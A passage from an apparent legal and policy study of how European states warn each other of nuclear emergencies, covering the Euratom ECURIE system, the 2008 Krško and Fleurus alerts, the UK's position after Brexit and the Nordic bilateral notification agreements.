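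Infringement cases are better suited to enforcing standing duties. A contact point that nobody staffs at weekends, or a refusal to take part in tests, would be a continuing breach, which the Commission could document and the member could correct before the deadline. These are also the failures that other governments most need to discover before an accident. Article 38 of the Euratom Treaty provides a faster route for urgent cases, though it would still take longer than a radioactive cloud takes to cross a border. The Commission can order a member to prevent a breach of the basic safety standards, and can go straight to the Court if the member does not comply.

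The Court therefore adds little during an emergency. At other times it gives the Commission some leverage over a careless ministry. The IAEA has no equivalent leverage over parties to the convention.

### Later Euratom rules

The 1987 Decision is still in force, but other Euratom laws have changed. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission concerning the implementation of Council Directive 96/29/Euratom* (1998) lists the Decision as one of seven laws that supplement the basic safety standards. The Communication also states that the 1996 directive would repeal the 1980 directive from 13 May 2000. That repeal ended the 1980 notification rule, which had not depended on protective measures. In 2013 the Council replaced the 1996 directive with Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which members had to put into national law by February 2018.

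Article 99 of the 2013 directive, headed *International cooperation*, applies to an emergency that occurs on a member's territory or is likely to have radiological consequences there. The member must promptly contact other members and non-member countries that may be involved or are likely to be affected. They are to share their assessments and coordinate protective measures and public information. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the member must contact every other member or only those that may be involved or affected.

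Unlike the duty in the 1987 Decision, this one applies even when a release threatens a neighbour but the accident state has ordered no measures to protect its own people. It may also start earlier than the convention's duty, because the directive defines an emergency to include a hazard that could lead to serious consequences. That seems to cover a damaged reactor whose operators still hope to prevent a release.

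Article 99 also requires members to coordinate, whereas the 1987 Decision requires them only to share information. Members do not have to agree, and coordination must not delay any necessary national action. That is the right order of priorities, since iodine tablets become less effective if negotiations delay their use. However, two neighbours can consult properly and still give people on either side of a border different advice.

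The directive leaves ECURIE in place. Article 99 requires members to use existing bilateral or international systems, as appropriate, and ECURIE is one of them. A government could therefore comply with Article 99 by sending a voluntary ECURIE message before its duty under the 1987 Decision arose. Article 99 does not list the data to send, set up contact points or make the Commission responsible for relaying messages.

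The remaining paragraphs of Article 99 cover matters outside an accident's first hours. Members must cooperate in advance on possible emergencies that could affect other countries. Subject to confidentiality rules, they must promptly share information when someone loses, steals or finds a dangerous radioactive source. If a thief drove such a source across two borders without any radioactive material escaping, neither of the older notification duties would apply. Members must also cooperate, where appropriate, during the transition from an emergency to long-term management of the contamination.

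A 2014 amendment to Euratom's separate directive on nuclear safety also requires members to ensure that their regulators and plant operators promptly inform the safety regulators of other members near a nuclear installation about less serious incidents as well as accidents. The directive defines an incident by its actual or potential significance for safety, so a leak of reactor coolant could qualify even if nothing left the building. The main drawback of a low reporting threshold is that people must read about small events at distant plants. Sending the reports only to regulators in nearby countries limits how many people have to do so.

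EU members' duty to warn others now comes from newer Euratom directives as well as the 1987 Decision. The directives cover earlier and smaller events, but in more general terms. The Decision is still the most specific about what to send and who forwards it.

### Participants outside the EU

Countries outside the EU can join ECURIE through an agreement with Euratom that the *Official Journal* published in April 2003. Under the Euratom Treaty, the Commission negotiates agreements with non-member states on the Council's instructions and needs the Council's approval, by qualified majority, to conclude them.

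According to Gaois, an Irish database of legal and other terms, the agreement was signed in Brussels on 29 January 2003 and entered into force thirteen years later, on 13 April 2016. In that time, all of the thirteen countries that were EU candidates in January 2003 except Turkey became members and so came under the 1987 Decision itself. Some non-members may have taken part before 2016, since EU Monitor's 2006 summary already describes the agreement as extending ECURIE to the candidate countries and Switzerland.

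ECURIE's current membership is harder to establish than it should be for an emergency system. All 27 EU members belong, because the 1987 Decision binds them. Unofficial lists add Switzerland, Norway and North Macedonia. The official summary names Switzerland and covers North Macedonia as a candidate country, but it does not mention Norway.

Serbia may be a fourth. The National Assembly's laws include a text that confirms the 2003 agreement and reproduces it in English and Serbian, which suggests that parliament approved it. Approval alone does not show that Serbia has completed the remaining steps or that its officials can send and receive messages.

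Countries share readings from their radiation monitoring stations through the European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP), but connecting to it does not make a country a participant in ECURIE. The European Commission's *Enhancing Radiological Data Exchange and Strengthening Cooperation in Nuclear Safety* (2025) describes a project to connect Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia to EURDEP. Three of the six had connected by August 2025 and a fourth was close, while the other two were still working on the necessary infrastructure.

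The project gives an idea of what the duties in Article 4 require. A government can report its protective measures with a telephone and a duty officer, but it needs working instruments and laboratories to report radiation levels. The EU funded the project, and the Joint Research Centre carried it out. The Commission pointed out that the EU's rules on radiation monitoring and emergency preparedness will become compulsory for the six when they join the EU. Candidates therefore have a reason to build these systems early that the EU's other neighbours do not.

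A non-EU country's obligations rest on an international agreement. The Commission can open infringement cases only against EU member states, so it could not take Switzerland or Norway to the Court for breaking the 1987 Decision. These countries take part because they want the information, and that may well be enough. Switzerland, for example, has EU members on almost every side and would gain little by not sending messages.

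### The United Kingdom since 2020

The United Kingdom, by contrast, left the EU and Euratom in January 2020 and, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, ceased to be part of ECURIE when the transition period ended on 31 December that year. The government's legislation website now marks the 1987 decision of the Council of the European Communities as "revoked". The department's report, which covers the period to 31 May 2025, still describes the country as outside ECURIE, though British agencies continue to contribute to EURDEP.

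The United Kingdom and Euratom had expected to keep working together on the subject. Their agreement on civil nuclear cooperation (Council of the European Union, *Cooperation on the Safe and Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, 2021) commits both to "continue to cooperate in the subject matters covered by" ECURIE and EURDEP. It also says the Community "may invite" the United Kingdom to take part in such systems as a non-member, so the United Kingdom has no right to an invitation. Euratom invited British regulators to observe two of its expert groups, and the government accepted in May 2021.

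Other parts of the agreement are firmer. Neither side may weaken the standards of emergency preparedness and response that they shared at the end of 2020, subject to developments in binding international standards. They must also continue to share information on emergency preparedness and response. If they cannot settle a dispute by negotiation and consultation, either can demand arbitration, and the tribunal's ruling is binding. A party cannot stall by refusing to name an arbitrator, because after thirty days the other may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

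That procedure would help little in a dispute over notification. A tribunal could hardly order the Community to issue an invitation that the agreement leaves to its discretion. It could perhaps rule that one side had stopped sharing information, but the agreement does not specify what each side must send or how soon. The nuclear safety article is also not among those whose serious breach would allow the other side to suspend cooperation, although the two sides could agree to add it.

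The first warning of a serious accident at a British plant should reach other countries much as it did before. According to the IAEA, the convention has been in force for the United Kingdom since 12 March 1990. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero would notify the IAEA and the countries that have bilateral agreements with the United Kingdom. The Commission would be notified as a party to the convention, and Article 5 of the 1987 Decision would then require it to forward the warning to all EU members.

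The differences would show in the following hours. If the British government evacuated a town after an accident that could not affect another country, it would no longer have to notify the Commission. After an accident in France, it would have no duty under Article 4 to report its food restrictions and readings, and no right to the same reports from 27 members. Food crosses the Channel in both directions every day, so both sides have lost useful information. British officials can still request it through the IAEA or from each government separately, but that takes longer than receiving everything from one source.

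Under Euratom law, EU members still have one duty towards the United Kingdom that it no longer has towards them. Article 99 of the 2013 directive requires them to contact non-member countries that an emergency is likely to affect, and to coordinate protective measures with them. If an accident happened on France's Channel coast, the French government would have to contact the British government and coordinate with it. If it didn't, the Commission could open a case against France, but the British government could not.

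British experts also still work with European colleagues through channels outside the Euratom system. British representatives have chaired a task force on the war in Ukraine, set up by an association of the heads of Europe's radiation protection authorities. The task force prepared information sheets on urgent protective measures for countries near Ukraine, so that governments could make common decisions if fighting caused a nuclear emergency. British agencies also modelled three possible emergencies at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, partly to support nearby European countries.

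## How ECURIE messages travel, and the Krško alert of 2008

The 1987 Decision leaves it to the Commission and the national authorities to agree on how messages travel. They have moved from special computers fitted with alarms to a secure website. On 4 June 2008, a leak at Slovenia's Krško nuclear power plant led the Commission to alert the whole EU, while Slovenia told some of its neighbours that the event was an exercise.

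### The route of a message

*International data and information exchange in Europe* (De Cort, de Vries and colleagues, 2011), written by four people who worked at the Commission, describes how ECURIE messages travel. Each country has a contact point and a competent authority. The competent authority is usually the country's nuclear safety or radiation protection regulator, which has the experts to assess what a message means. At the Commission, the security office in Brussels is the contact point, and the radiation protection unit of the energy department, in Luxembourg, is the competent authority.

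A national authority fills in a notification and sends it to the Commission. The Commission authenticates it by checking that it came from that authority, then forwards it to all members' contact points. Members then report updates, protective measures and readings through the same system. A false alert sent in another country's name could empty shops and close borders within hours, so authentication is worth a short delay.

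Most of an ECURIE message consists of fixed fields. De Cort (2018), in *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform EURDEP*, lists fields for the nature of the event, the condition of the plant, the actual and potential release, the weather, protective actions and public information. The sender can add free text and attachments. Because the fields are fixed, a duty officer in Helsinki can find the release estimate in a Greek message without waiting for a translator.

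De Cort's slides clear up some of the confusion about membership. They list Switzerland, North Macedonia and Norway as full members alongside the EU states, and Iceland, Montenegro, Serbia and Turkey as candidates. De Cort worked for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, so it seems safe to count Norway as a member, and Serbia had apparently not become a full member by March 2018.

### From CoDecS to WebECURIE

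In the early system, each country had a Windows computer with a program called CoDecS for writing, sending and receiving messages. An alarm box connected to the computer alerted the duty officer when a message arrived, according to CORDIS's 2006 notice *Call for tenders for development of ECURIE and call-out systems*.

CoDecS looked like an e-mail program and used the same transmission protocol, but it opened a direct connection between the sender's and recipient's computers, so the sender got immediate confirmation of receipt. Ordinary e-mail passes through intermediate servers that may hold it for a while, and the sender cannot be sure that it has arrived. Each CoDecS message also had a digital signature, which let the recipient check who had sent it and whether anyone had altered it. The signature did not verify that the contents were correct, so an officer who picked the wrong form would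 still produce a validly signed message.

The 2006 notice invited companies to build two systems that would telephone national authorities automatically, and a web application to replace the computers. Each telephone system was to have four to sixteen lines. If each call took two minutes, a system with four lines would reach thirty authorities in about sixteen minutes, and one with sixteen lines would do so in about four minutes.

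The replacement, a website called WebECURIE, took years. In 2011 De Cort and colleagues still expected it to open in 2012. It was in use by 2018, with fax as the backup. Its login page shows a software release dated 14 July 2026, so the European Commission is evidently still maintaining it.

WebECURIE lets duty officers respond from anywhere with an internet connection. It was also designed to make a long emergency easier to follow. With CoDecS, officials had to piece together the current situation from a series of messages, some of which corrected earlier ones. The plans for WebECURIE included a status board with the latest information from every country, with a one-page summary for ministers and full detail for experts. Users would also be able to check which authority had changed a figure.

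A faulty CoDecS computer cut off only one office, and the Commission kept two running at each of its own offices. But if the central WebECURIE site failed, every member would lose it at once. The 2006 notice therefore required mirror sites, which are copies of the website on other servers. The fax backup serves the same purpose.

Neither system was designed for large numbers of radiation readings, because officers had to type the data in by hand. The readings go through EURDEP, the automatic platform that the United Kingdom and several Balkan countries also use. By 2018 it had about 5,100 gamma radiation monitoring stations in 39 European countries. De Cort and colleagues write that taking part in EURDEP officially fulfils ECURIE members' duty to report environmental readings. Reporting them during an emergency therefore takes a crisis centre almost no work, whereas typing them in would have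 taken hours.

### The IAEA's parallel website

An EU member that has a serious accident usually has to notify the IAEA as well. The IAEA's *Emergency notification and reporting* describes the agency's secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), which countries use for urgent notifications and follow-up information. USIE serves much the same purpose as WebECURIE, but for far more countries.

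If the two systems used different forms, an officer would have to enter the same facts twice. This would take time, and a typing mistake could lead the IAEA and the Commission to circulate different figures for the same release. The two organisations therefore agreed on a common set of facts to report and a common data format, the International Radiological Information Exchange (IRIX). They published version 1.0 of the format in March 2013. Authorities can use it to send information to both organisations, which can also exchange messages with each other without converting them.

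The two systems share a format but still have separate websites and different recipients, so an officer can send a message to one and forget the other, or label the same event differently in each.

### Checks and exercises

In 2011 the Commission's software automatically checked the CoDecS computers in all member states every day. Several times a year, the energy department also contacted the national offices without warning to see whether someone would respond, which the daily check could not show. Once a year it ran a full accident simulation to train the national experts. De Cort and colleagues give no figures for how often an office failed to respond.

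The ECURIE exercise of 13 and 14 October 2015 simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant and a magnitude 7 earthquake that worsened its consequences, according to *ECURIE Exercise 2015 Nuclear emergency International test* (2015) by ISPRA, the Italian environmental institute. ISPRA activated its nuclear emergency centre for the exercise.

The IAEA's exercises can be much larger. One in July 2008 simulated an accident at the Laguna Verde plant in Mexico and ran continuously for 48 hours. The Republic of Slovenia's *Annual Report 2008 on the Radiation and Nuclear Safety* says 74 states and ten international organisations took part. Slovenia participated five weeks after its own alert.

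### Alert messages and information messages

ECURIE has two types of message. An alert message is the notification that the 1987 Decision requires, so sending one implies that a government has decided to protect its public. An information message is voluntary and covers smaller events. The Commission introduced it in 2001, presumably because authorities had no suitable way to report an event that other countries might hear about but did not need to act on.

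Public counts of ECURIE messages are old. Andris Piebalgs, the EU's energy commissioner until February 2010, told Rebecca Harms, a member of the European Parliament, that there had been more than twenty information messages since 2001. In June 2008 his spokesman said that members had reported two incidents in 2005, two in 2006, none in 2007 and three so far in 2008, according to a report by the news agency dpa, carried by Trend as *EU defends Slovenia nuclear alert, promises more in future* (2008). One of the three was the arrest of two men at Sweden's Oskarshamn plant after guards found traces of explosive on a bag.

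Two alert messages are documented, both from the summer of 2008. The Commission does not appear to have published a later total for either type of message, so there may have been others.

Members sent only a few information messages a year, too few to make anyone stop reading them. The EU had well over a hundred reactors at the time, which must have had more minor faults than that, so members evidently reported only the faults they thought other governments would want to hear about.

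### Krško by the clock

Slovenia and Croatia jointly own the Krško plant, which is in Slovenia near their border. On 4 June 2008 a valve failed on a narrow pipe used to measure temperature, and reactor coolant leaked out at about three cubic metres an hour. The plant's rules required the operators to shut down the reactor for a leak of that size. NEK's *Information on unusual event* (2008), the operator's account, reports that nothing was released into the environment and that the plant's safety systems were not needed. Dalton and Shepherd's *Provisional Level 0 INES Rating For Incident At Slovenia’s Krsko* (2008) reports a provisional rating of 0 on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs from 0 (no safety significance) to 7.

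The times below come mainly from NEK and the Republic of Slovenia's annual report. The time of the first news report comes from *Incident dans la centrale nucléaire de KRSKO en Slovénie* (2008), a note by IRSN, the French radiation protection institute.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:07 | Operators notice the leak |
| 15:56 | The plant declares an "unusual event", the lowest of four emergency levels |
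| 16:09 | The duty inspector informs the director of Slovenia's nuclear regulator, who calls in part of its emergency team |
| 16:50 | Operators begin to reduce the reactor's power |
| 17:38 | The regulator sends its first ECURIE message to the Commission |
| 18:00 | The Commission forwards the message to the national centres |
| 18:16 | The regulator issues a press release |
| 18:35 to 19:00 | The regulator sends reports to the IAEA, Austria, Hungary, Croatia and Italy |
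| About 19:30 | The Commission issues its own press release |
| 19:48 | The news agency AFP reports the alert |
| 19:50 | The chain reaction in the reactor stops |
| 12:40 the next day | The plant declares the event over |

The European Commission's press release (2008) confirms that the Commission was informed at 17:38. Trend mistakenly gives this as the time of the leak.

Slovenia took two and a half hours to send the message, and the Commission took another 22 minutes to forward it. In two and a half hours, a wind of 18 kilometres an hour would carry a release about 45 kilometres, and Zagreb, the Croatian capital, is about 30 kilometres from the plant. The regulator had no release to report, though, and would presumably have moved faster if it had. Because most of the delay came before the message reached ECURIE, better software in Brussels would hardly have shortened it.

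### Which message said "exercise"

The next day, Austria's environment minister, Josef Pröll, complained that Slovenia had raised an alarm across Europe while telling Austria, Italy and Hungary that it was only an exercise. Janez Podobnik, his Slovenian counterpart, apologised at a meeting of EU environment ministers in Luxembourg. He said the regulator had used a form marked "exercise" and had corrected the error within minutes. The Commission received a correct message and only the neighbours received the wrong one, according to AtomWatch's *Slovenia under fire for misreporting nuclear plant shutdown* (2008), a blog's copy of an AFP report.

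Other reports tell it differently:

- World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* suggests that the regulator may have sent the wrong form to ECURIE, which made the leak look serious enough for an alert.
- Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, blames the Commission's own message to governments, which it says described the event as a drill.
- Digges (2008), writing for the environmental group Bellona, has Slovenia sending the wrong form to its neighbours before it alerted the Commission, which left Austria, Croatia and Hungary without proper information for some hours.

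AFP's version is the best supported. Podobnik admitted the mistake even though it embarrassed his government, and Pröll named the countries affected. DW's *Nuclear Alert* (2008) also quotes Pröll asking why the "directly affected neighbours" had received a test announcement. If the Commission had called the event a drill in its message to all governments, ministers from more distant countries would probably have complained too.

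A form marked "exercise" would have made the leak look less serious, so it cannot explain the alarm that World Nuclear News describes. The magazine may have merged two separate mistakes. The regulator told the neighbours that the event was an exercise, and it sent ECURIE a stronger message when an information message would have been enough.

Digges's order of events conflicts with the regulator's timeline, in which the neighbours heard from Slovenia almost an hour after the Commission did. But the Republic of Slovenia's annual report does not mention the "exercise" form, so its timeline may omit an earlier message. It is also unclear how long the mistake lasted, because Podobnik says a few minutes and Digges says a few hours.

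Pavle Kalinić, whom Digges describes as the head of Croatia's emergencies bureau, said he had heard about the leak from "friends from Austria". The annual report lists Croatia among the countries Slovenia informed by 19:00. Both could be true if the message reached one Croatian office and was not passed on. A Croatian radio station blamed the national electricity company, which co-owns the plant, for keeping the event secret for more than three hours.

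Reports also disagree about whether ECURIE had been used before. AFP and dpa called the Krško alert the system's first activation. But according to DW, the Commission's spokesman Ferran Tarradellas said the system was used frequently, though warnings were seldom serious enough to forward to every member. Information messages had existed for seven years, so the Krško alert cannot have been the first ECURIE message of any kind. It was most probably the first alert message sent to all members.

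### An alert that nobody had to send

Neither the 1987 Decision nor the Early Notification Convention required Slovenia to notify anyone. Andrej Stritar, director of the Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration, wrote that evening that there had been no release and no need for protective measures outside the plant. His statement appears in Dutch parliamentary papers under the title *Berichtgeving Sloveense overheid*.

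The ECURIE members and the Commission met in Brussels that November to review the event, and they too concluded that Slovenia had not needed to send an alert message. They accepted that the regulator had followed its procedures, under which it communicated openly and reported even minor events.

Choosing the wrong type of message mattered because an official in Lisbon who received an alert message had reason to believe that Slovenia was evacuating people or restricting food. The official would have had to read the details to learn that it was doing neither, and journalists had only the press releases.

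The Commission published its press release about twenty minutes before the reactor's chain reaction stopped. According to DW's *EU Issues Alert After Incident at Slovenian Nuclear Plant* (2008), the Commission said the operators had stopped the plant as a precaution and there had been no discharge into the environment. The word "alert" made a stronger impression than these reassurances. IRSN received many requests for explanations from the French press, and journalists pressed authorities across Europe until the next day. Slovenia's regulator, which had 46 employees at the end of that year, had to answer them while still supervising the shutdown.

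The next day, the Commission's spokesmen denied that it had spread panic. They called the episode a good example of transparency, said openness was the best way to reassure citizens, and promised to inform the public about every such incident in future. Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power, was puzzled that the Commission had used a system meant for major accidents. Slovenia's environment ministry said people could have understood the message as a warning of possible serious consequences. Germany's environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said he would rather have unnecessary alerts than too few.

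By November the Commission had changed its position somewhat. Its representatives agreed that the press release had been too alarming. They kept the right to inform the public about similar events but promised to consult the country concerned first. The Commission also wrote clearer criteria for when to report, and members were to announce such events in information messages with the new keyword "incident".

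This was a sensible correction, because it kept the early report and removed the misleading label. The promise to consult carries a small risk, since a government that wanted to avoid publicity could delay its reply. But the Commission did not promise to wait for consent.

A commission of inquiry appointed by the Slovenian government found that officials had acted broadly as expected, with some deficiencies. It recommended better procedures for informing others in an emergency, regular exercises, and work with the European Commission on how to handle similar cases.

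### Two channels, two stories

One lesson from Krško is that a second channel can protect people against a mistake in the first. If Austria had relied only on direct messages from Slovenia, its duty officer would have read the word "exercise" and might well have done nothing. The ECURIE message to Austria correctly described the same event, and the conflict between the two messages gave officials a reason to telephone Slovenia. In an accident with a large release, such a call could save hours.

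The evidence that this happened is weaker. If the regulator's timeline is complete, Austria received the correct message through ECURIE at 18:00 and the wrong one at least 35 minutes later. In that case, ECURIE had nothing to correct, and the direct message created confusion. Podobnik's statement also does not make clear who noticed the mistake. The regulator's staff may have found it themselves, or an Austrian official may have called to ask why the two messages disagreed.

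Croatia, which co-owned the plant with Slovenia, may have depended entirely on Slovenia's direct message. It was not yet an EU member, and dpa reported that the ECURIE alert went to the 27 members and Switzerland. De Cort and colleagues include Croatia in ECURIE, but they were writing three years later, and it may have joined after June 2008.

The opposite lesson is that every additional channel gives the sender another chance to contradict itself. The regulator had to write to the Commission, the IAEA and four neighbours while a reactor was shutting down. Emergency offices fill in exercise forms far more often than real ones, so somebody could easily pick up the wrong one. The contradiction did more political damage than the leak. Pröll said it put "a serious question mark" over Austria's confidence in the Slovenian alarm system.

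On balance, two channels were better than one. Contradictory messages are annoying, but recipients can spot the contradiction and resolve it by telephone, whereas an error in a single message may go unnoticed until somebody measures radiation. This works only if recipients compare the messages, which they may not do if the two go to different offices. Senders can reduce the risk of contradictions by preparing one report and sending the same text to everyone. The common data format that the Commission and the IAEA later adopted makes this easier for their two systems, but it does not cover a fax that a regulator sends directly to a neighbour.

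### The Fleurus alert

The other documented alert message came twelve weeks later, from Belgium. A plant at Fleurus that makes radioisotopes for medicine had released radioactive iodine gas. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the release began on the weekend of 23 and 24 August 2008 and that the Belgian regulator learned of it at 17:30 on 25 August. According to the European Commission's *ECURIE ALERT* (2008), the event was rated 3 on the international scale on 26 August. The Commission received the alert at 23:31 on 28 August and forwarded it to all members and Switzerland.

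Belgium sent the alert after deciding to restrict consumption of local vegetables and milk. According to Reuters' *Belgium restricts local food after radioactive leak*, grass samples had shown more contamination than expected, and the restrictions applied up to five kilometres northeast of the plant.

The Commission received Belgium's alert message more than three days after the regulator learned of the release. At Krško, where nothing had escaped, an alert went out within two and a half hours. Belgium did not necessarily break the 1987 Decision, because its decision to restrict food was the trigger for the alert, and that decision had to wait for the samples. Belgium was free to send an information message in the meantime.

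The case also helps clarify what counts as "wide-spread" measures. Belgium sent an alert message for food restrictions in part of a five-kilometre circle, and the Commission handled it as an alert. That fits the broader reading of "wide-spread", under which advice to everyone in a small area is enough. But this is only one case, and Belgium may simply have preferred to be cautious in the summer of the Krško alert.

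### ECURIE during Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, members used ECURIE mainly to share measurements. The European Food Safety Authority reported on 25 March that governments and the Commission were exchanging the latest information on contamination from Japan through ECURIE and RASFF, the EU's warning system for unsafe food (EFSA 2011).

The European Commission's (2011) regulation on food imports from Japan called on members to report all their test results through the same two systems. Members therefore had a reason to send food results even if none of them had taken the widespread measures that trigger the reporting duties in the 1987 Decision.

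Air measurements were harder to collect. De Cort and colleagues write that the highest concentrations over Europe were between 1,000 and 10,000 times lower than after Chernobyl, too low for the automatic gamma stations to detect. The Commission therefore asked for results from high-volume samplers, which draw large amounts of air through a filter that a laboratory then analyses. About twelve countries sent their results in the EURDEP format during March and April. Another seventeen used other formats, and staff had to convert some of these by hand before adding them to the system.

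## The Nordic agreements

The Nordic governments have promised each other more than the Early Notification Convention or the 1987 Decision requires. They report some abnormal events at nuclear plants even when no radioactive material has escaped, and they exchange technical information about the plants in ordinary times. These duties grew over more than twenty years from an agreement on emergency help that did not require anyone to give a warning.

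### From emergency help to consultation

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed that first agreement with the IAEA in Vienna on 17 October 1963, more than 22 years before Chernobyl. The *Nordic Mutual Emergency Assistance Agreement in connection with radiation accidents* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1965) sets the terms on which one country may use another's staff and equipment after a radiation accident. The country that asks for help directs the foreign staff, normally repays the costs, and takes on most claims for damage. No country has to send help. The agreement settles money and liability in advance so officials do not have to negotiate them during an emergency.

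A country may withdraw its help if it needs the people and equipment at home. After an accident that contaminated the whole region, every Nordic country might need its own people and equipment at the same time.

Two clauses deal with information. Under the first, once a country has told the IAEA's Director General about an emergency, he may, in consultation with that country, send an observer to investigate. The 1986 convention has no similar clause. Under the second, a helping country may not comment publicly on the accident, or pass on what it learns under the agreement, unless the country it is helping consents. A Swedish team working in Denmark, for example, would have needed Danish permission to share its findings with Finland.

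On 15 November 1976, the four governments exchanged notes on nuclear installations near their borders. (The Swedish text of one later treaty dates the exchange to October, but the Finnish text gives November.) Finlex, Finland's legal database, carries the guidelines they adopted under the title *Exchange of Notes between Denmark, Finland, Norway, and Sweden*. A country that plans such an installation is to send its neighbour the relevant documents on the site, the construction and operating licences, and any later change to the licence conditions. The documents must arrive early enough for the licensing authorities to consider the neighbour's comments before they decide. Either country can ask for consultations if it gives reasons.

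The neighbour must deal with the documents without delay and, on request, help collect facts, such as where its people live, that the licensing authorities need for their safety assessment. The company applying for the licence pays for this.

The neighbour cannot veto the plant, however, and the country building it may send nothing if it considers the installation unimportant for the neighbour's safety. That leaves the judgement to the government with the most reason to avoid objections. Developers now look far beyond the border when assessing whom to consult. For a planned nuclear plant at Värö on Sweden's west coast, about 50 kilometres from the Danish island of Læsø, the state-owned power company Vattenfall considered land up to 800 kilometres away.

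### What Denmark wanted to know about Barsebäck

The guidelines came too late for Barsebäck, the nuclear power plant that worried Denmark most. It stood on the Swedish side of the strait between the two countries, only 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. According to an industry history of the plant, the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1*, its two reactors started up in 1975 and 1977, so the first was already running when the four governments exchanged notes.

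A wind of 18 kilometres an hour would have carried a release from Barsebäck to Copenhagen in a little over an hour. Even with an immediate warning, the Danish authorities would have had almost no time to learn how the plant worked, what it could release and what the Swedish alarm levels meant, so they needed to know these things beforehand. The convention does not help with this, because it requires information only after an accident.

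Sweden and Denmark signed an agreement about the plant on 11 April 1985, a year before Chernobyl. The IAEA's collection of nuclear safety agreements has the Swedish text. The Swedish government undertook to see that a Danish authority received:

- monthly, quarterly and annual operating reports, and half-yearly reports on safety-related events
- the plant's safety reports and its technical safety rules
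- the Swedish nuclear inspectorate's periodic safety reviews of the plant
- documents on changes to the plant that affected safety
- accounts of faults in safety equipment and of what was done about them

If a serious operating disturbance occurred, the inspectorate was to inform a named Danish contact directly and as soon as possible. A Danish expert who had read several years of these reports could learn far more from a short emergency message than one who knew only the plant's name and location.

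The two governments also agreed to coordinate their alarm levels and to inform the public in both countries as close to the same time as possible. Each was to let the other's officials take part in relevant exercises and courses.

Denmark also agreed to let its public see all the documents it received and to tell Sweden how Danish authorities reacted to them. Under the 1963 rule, by contrast, a helping country needed consent to say anything in public. Danish officials were under pressure to show their citizens that they understood the risk, and keeping the reports secret would not have helped them do that.

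The commitments were fairly weak. Each government promised to "work for" the exchange of information, Swedish secrecy law still applied, and either side could leave with six months' notice.

The information did not settle the dispute either. Access to the safety reports helped Denmark prepare for an accident but gave it no say in whether the reactors ran, and many Danes did not want a nuclear plant opposite their capital. *To trust or not to trust?*, a study of Danish-Swedish relations over Barsebäck, describes tensions that lasted until the plant closed. Sweden shut one reactor in November 1999 and the other in May 2005.

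The question may return, since local politicians in the Swedish municipality of Kävlinge were looking into a new plant at Barsebäck in October 2025, according to DK Havenergi's *Swedish politicians consider possible new nuclear power plant in Barsebäck* (2025). If the plan went ahead, the 1976 guidelines would let Denmark comment before Sweden chose the site, an opportunity they did not give Denmark in the 1970s.

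### A duty that can begin before an emergency

After Chernobyl, the Nordic governments extended this kind of exchange to all their reactors and added a firm duty to notify. Denmark and Sweden signed their agreement on 21 October 1986, less than four weeks after governments adopted the worldwide convention and six days before it took effect. Finland signed similar agreements with Sweden and Norway on 25 February 1987.

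Each agreement obliges the two countries to notify each other directly of any accident that the convention covers. Article 4 adds a wider trigger, whose wording varies between agreements. Under the Danish–Swedish agreement, a country must notify the other immediately, and report how the event develops, when an abnormal safety-related event at a nuclear facility leads it to inform the public or raise its preparedness inside or outside the plant. This duty applies even if no release has occurred or is likely.

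The Finnish–Swedish agreement is narrower. The unofficial English translation in the IAEA collection refers to an abnormal safety-related event "which may have effects outside the facilities". The translation mentions only events about which the public is informed, omitting a phrase in the binding Swedish and Finnish texts that also includes events that lead to raised preparedness. A reader who relied on the English might conclude that a government could avoid the duty to notify by saying nothing in public.

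The Krško leak of 2008 shows how much the wording matters. Under the Danish–Swedish wording, the duty to notify would have begun when Slovenia's regulator called in part of its emergency team, which surely counts as raised preparedness. On Slovenia's own timeline, that was more than two hours before the neighbours received their reports. Under the Finnish–Swedish wording, the duty would have depended on whether the leak might have had effects outside the plant, and officials could have argued either way while coolant was still escaping.

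Using public information as a trigger for notification is unusual, but it suits neighbours who follow each other's news. Danes can read Swedish newspapers with little difficulty, and Swedish is an official language in Finland. If the Swedish authorities announced a problem at a reactor, journalists in Copenhagen would soon call the Danish regulator, which would look foolish if it knew less than they did. The trigger is also easy to check, because a press release shows when it was issued.

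A government could avoid this part of the agreement by announcing nothing and leaving preparedness unchanged. This creates a temptation to withhold announcements, much as the 1987 Decision creates a temptation to withhold protective measures. The temptation is weaker in the Nordic case because raising preparedness inside a plant is a routine technical step, often the operator's responsibility, and skipping it would leave the plant's staff less ready for an accident.

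Article 7 requires a country that registers abnormal radiation levels to notify the other if those levels lead it to inform the public or raise preparedness, even if the radiation came from somewhere else. If these agreements had existed on 28 April 1986, they would have obliged Sweden to warn Finland and Denmark, which the convention would not have required.

The phrase "abnormal safety-related event" is vague, and the Finnish agreements leave the two regulators to define both it and abnormal radiation. This is sensible because governments rarely reopen a treaty, while regulators can change a technical threshold at an ordinary meeting.

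The agreements also require regular reports on how each country's plants operate and on safety improvements. If the Danish authorities cannot judge the safety of a Swedish facility from the information they have received, they have a right to ask for consultations. The Finnish–Swedish agreement limits such consultations to the risk of abnormal releases. All of this is subject to national secrecy laws, as under the Barsebäck agreement.

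### From treaty to duty officer

Duty officers need more precise instructions than a treaty provides. In *The Nordic Manual (NORMAN)* (2006, revised November 2019), the radiation and nuclear safety authorities of Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden turn the bilateral duties into a common working procedure. Iceland did not sign the 1963 agreement and has no nuclear power plants, but its authority takes part on the same terms.

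The treaties link two states at a time. The manual's most important change is that an authority informs all the others simultaneously. It does so without waiting for them to ask, and tells each recipient that the rest have the message too. This reduces the risk of contradictory messages like those about Krško. The authorities also pass on to each other what they learn through agreements with countries outside the group, so a Russian message to Finland should reach Norway, Denmark and the others.

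Many of the instructions guard against ordinary office failures:

- Messages go to official contact points, so they do not depend on one official knowing another.
- Important information goes out in writing and in English. A telephone call or video conference can only supplement it.
- Each authority marks unverified data as unverified, and recipients may not pass it on without the sender's consent.
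- Members of the joint working group keep contact details current, even when a change will last only a short time.

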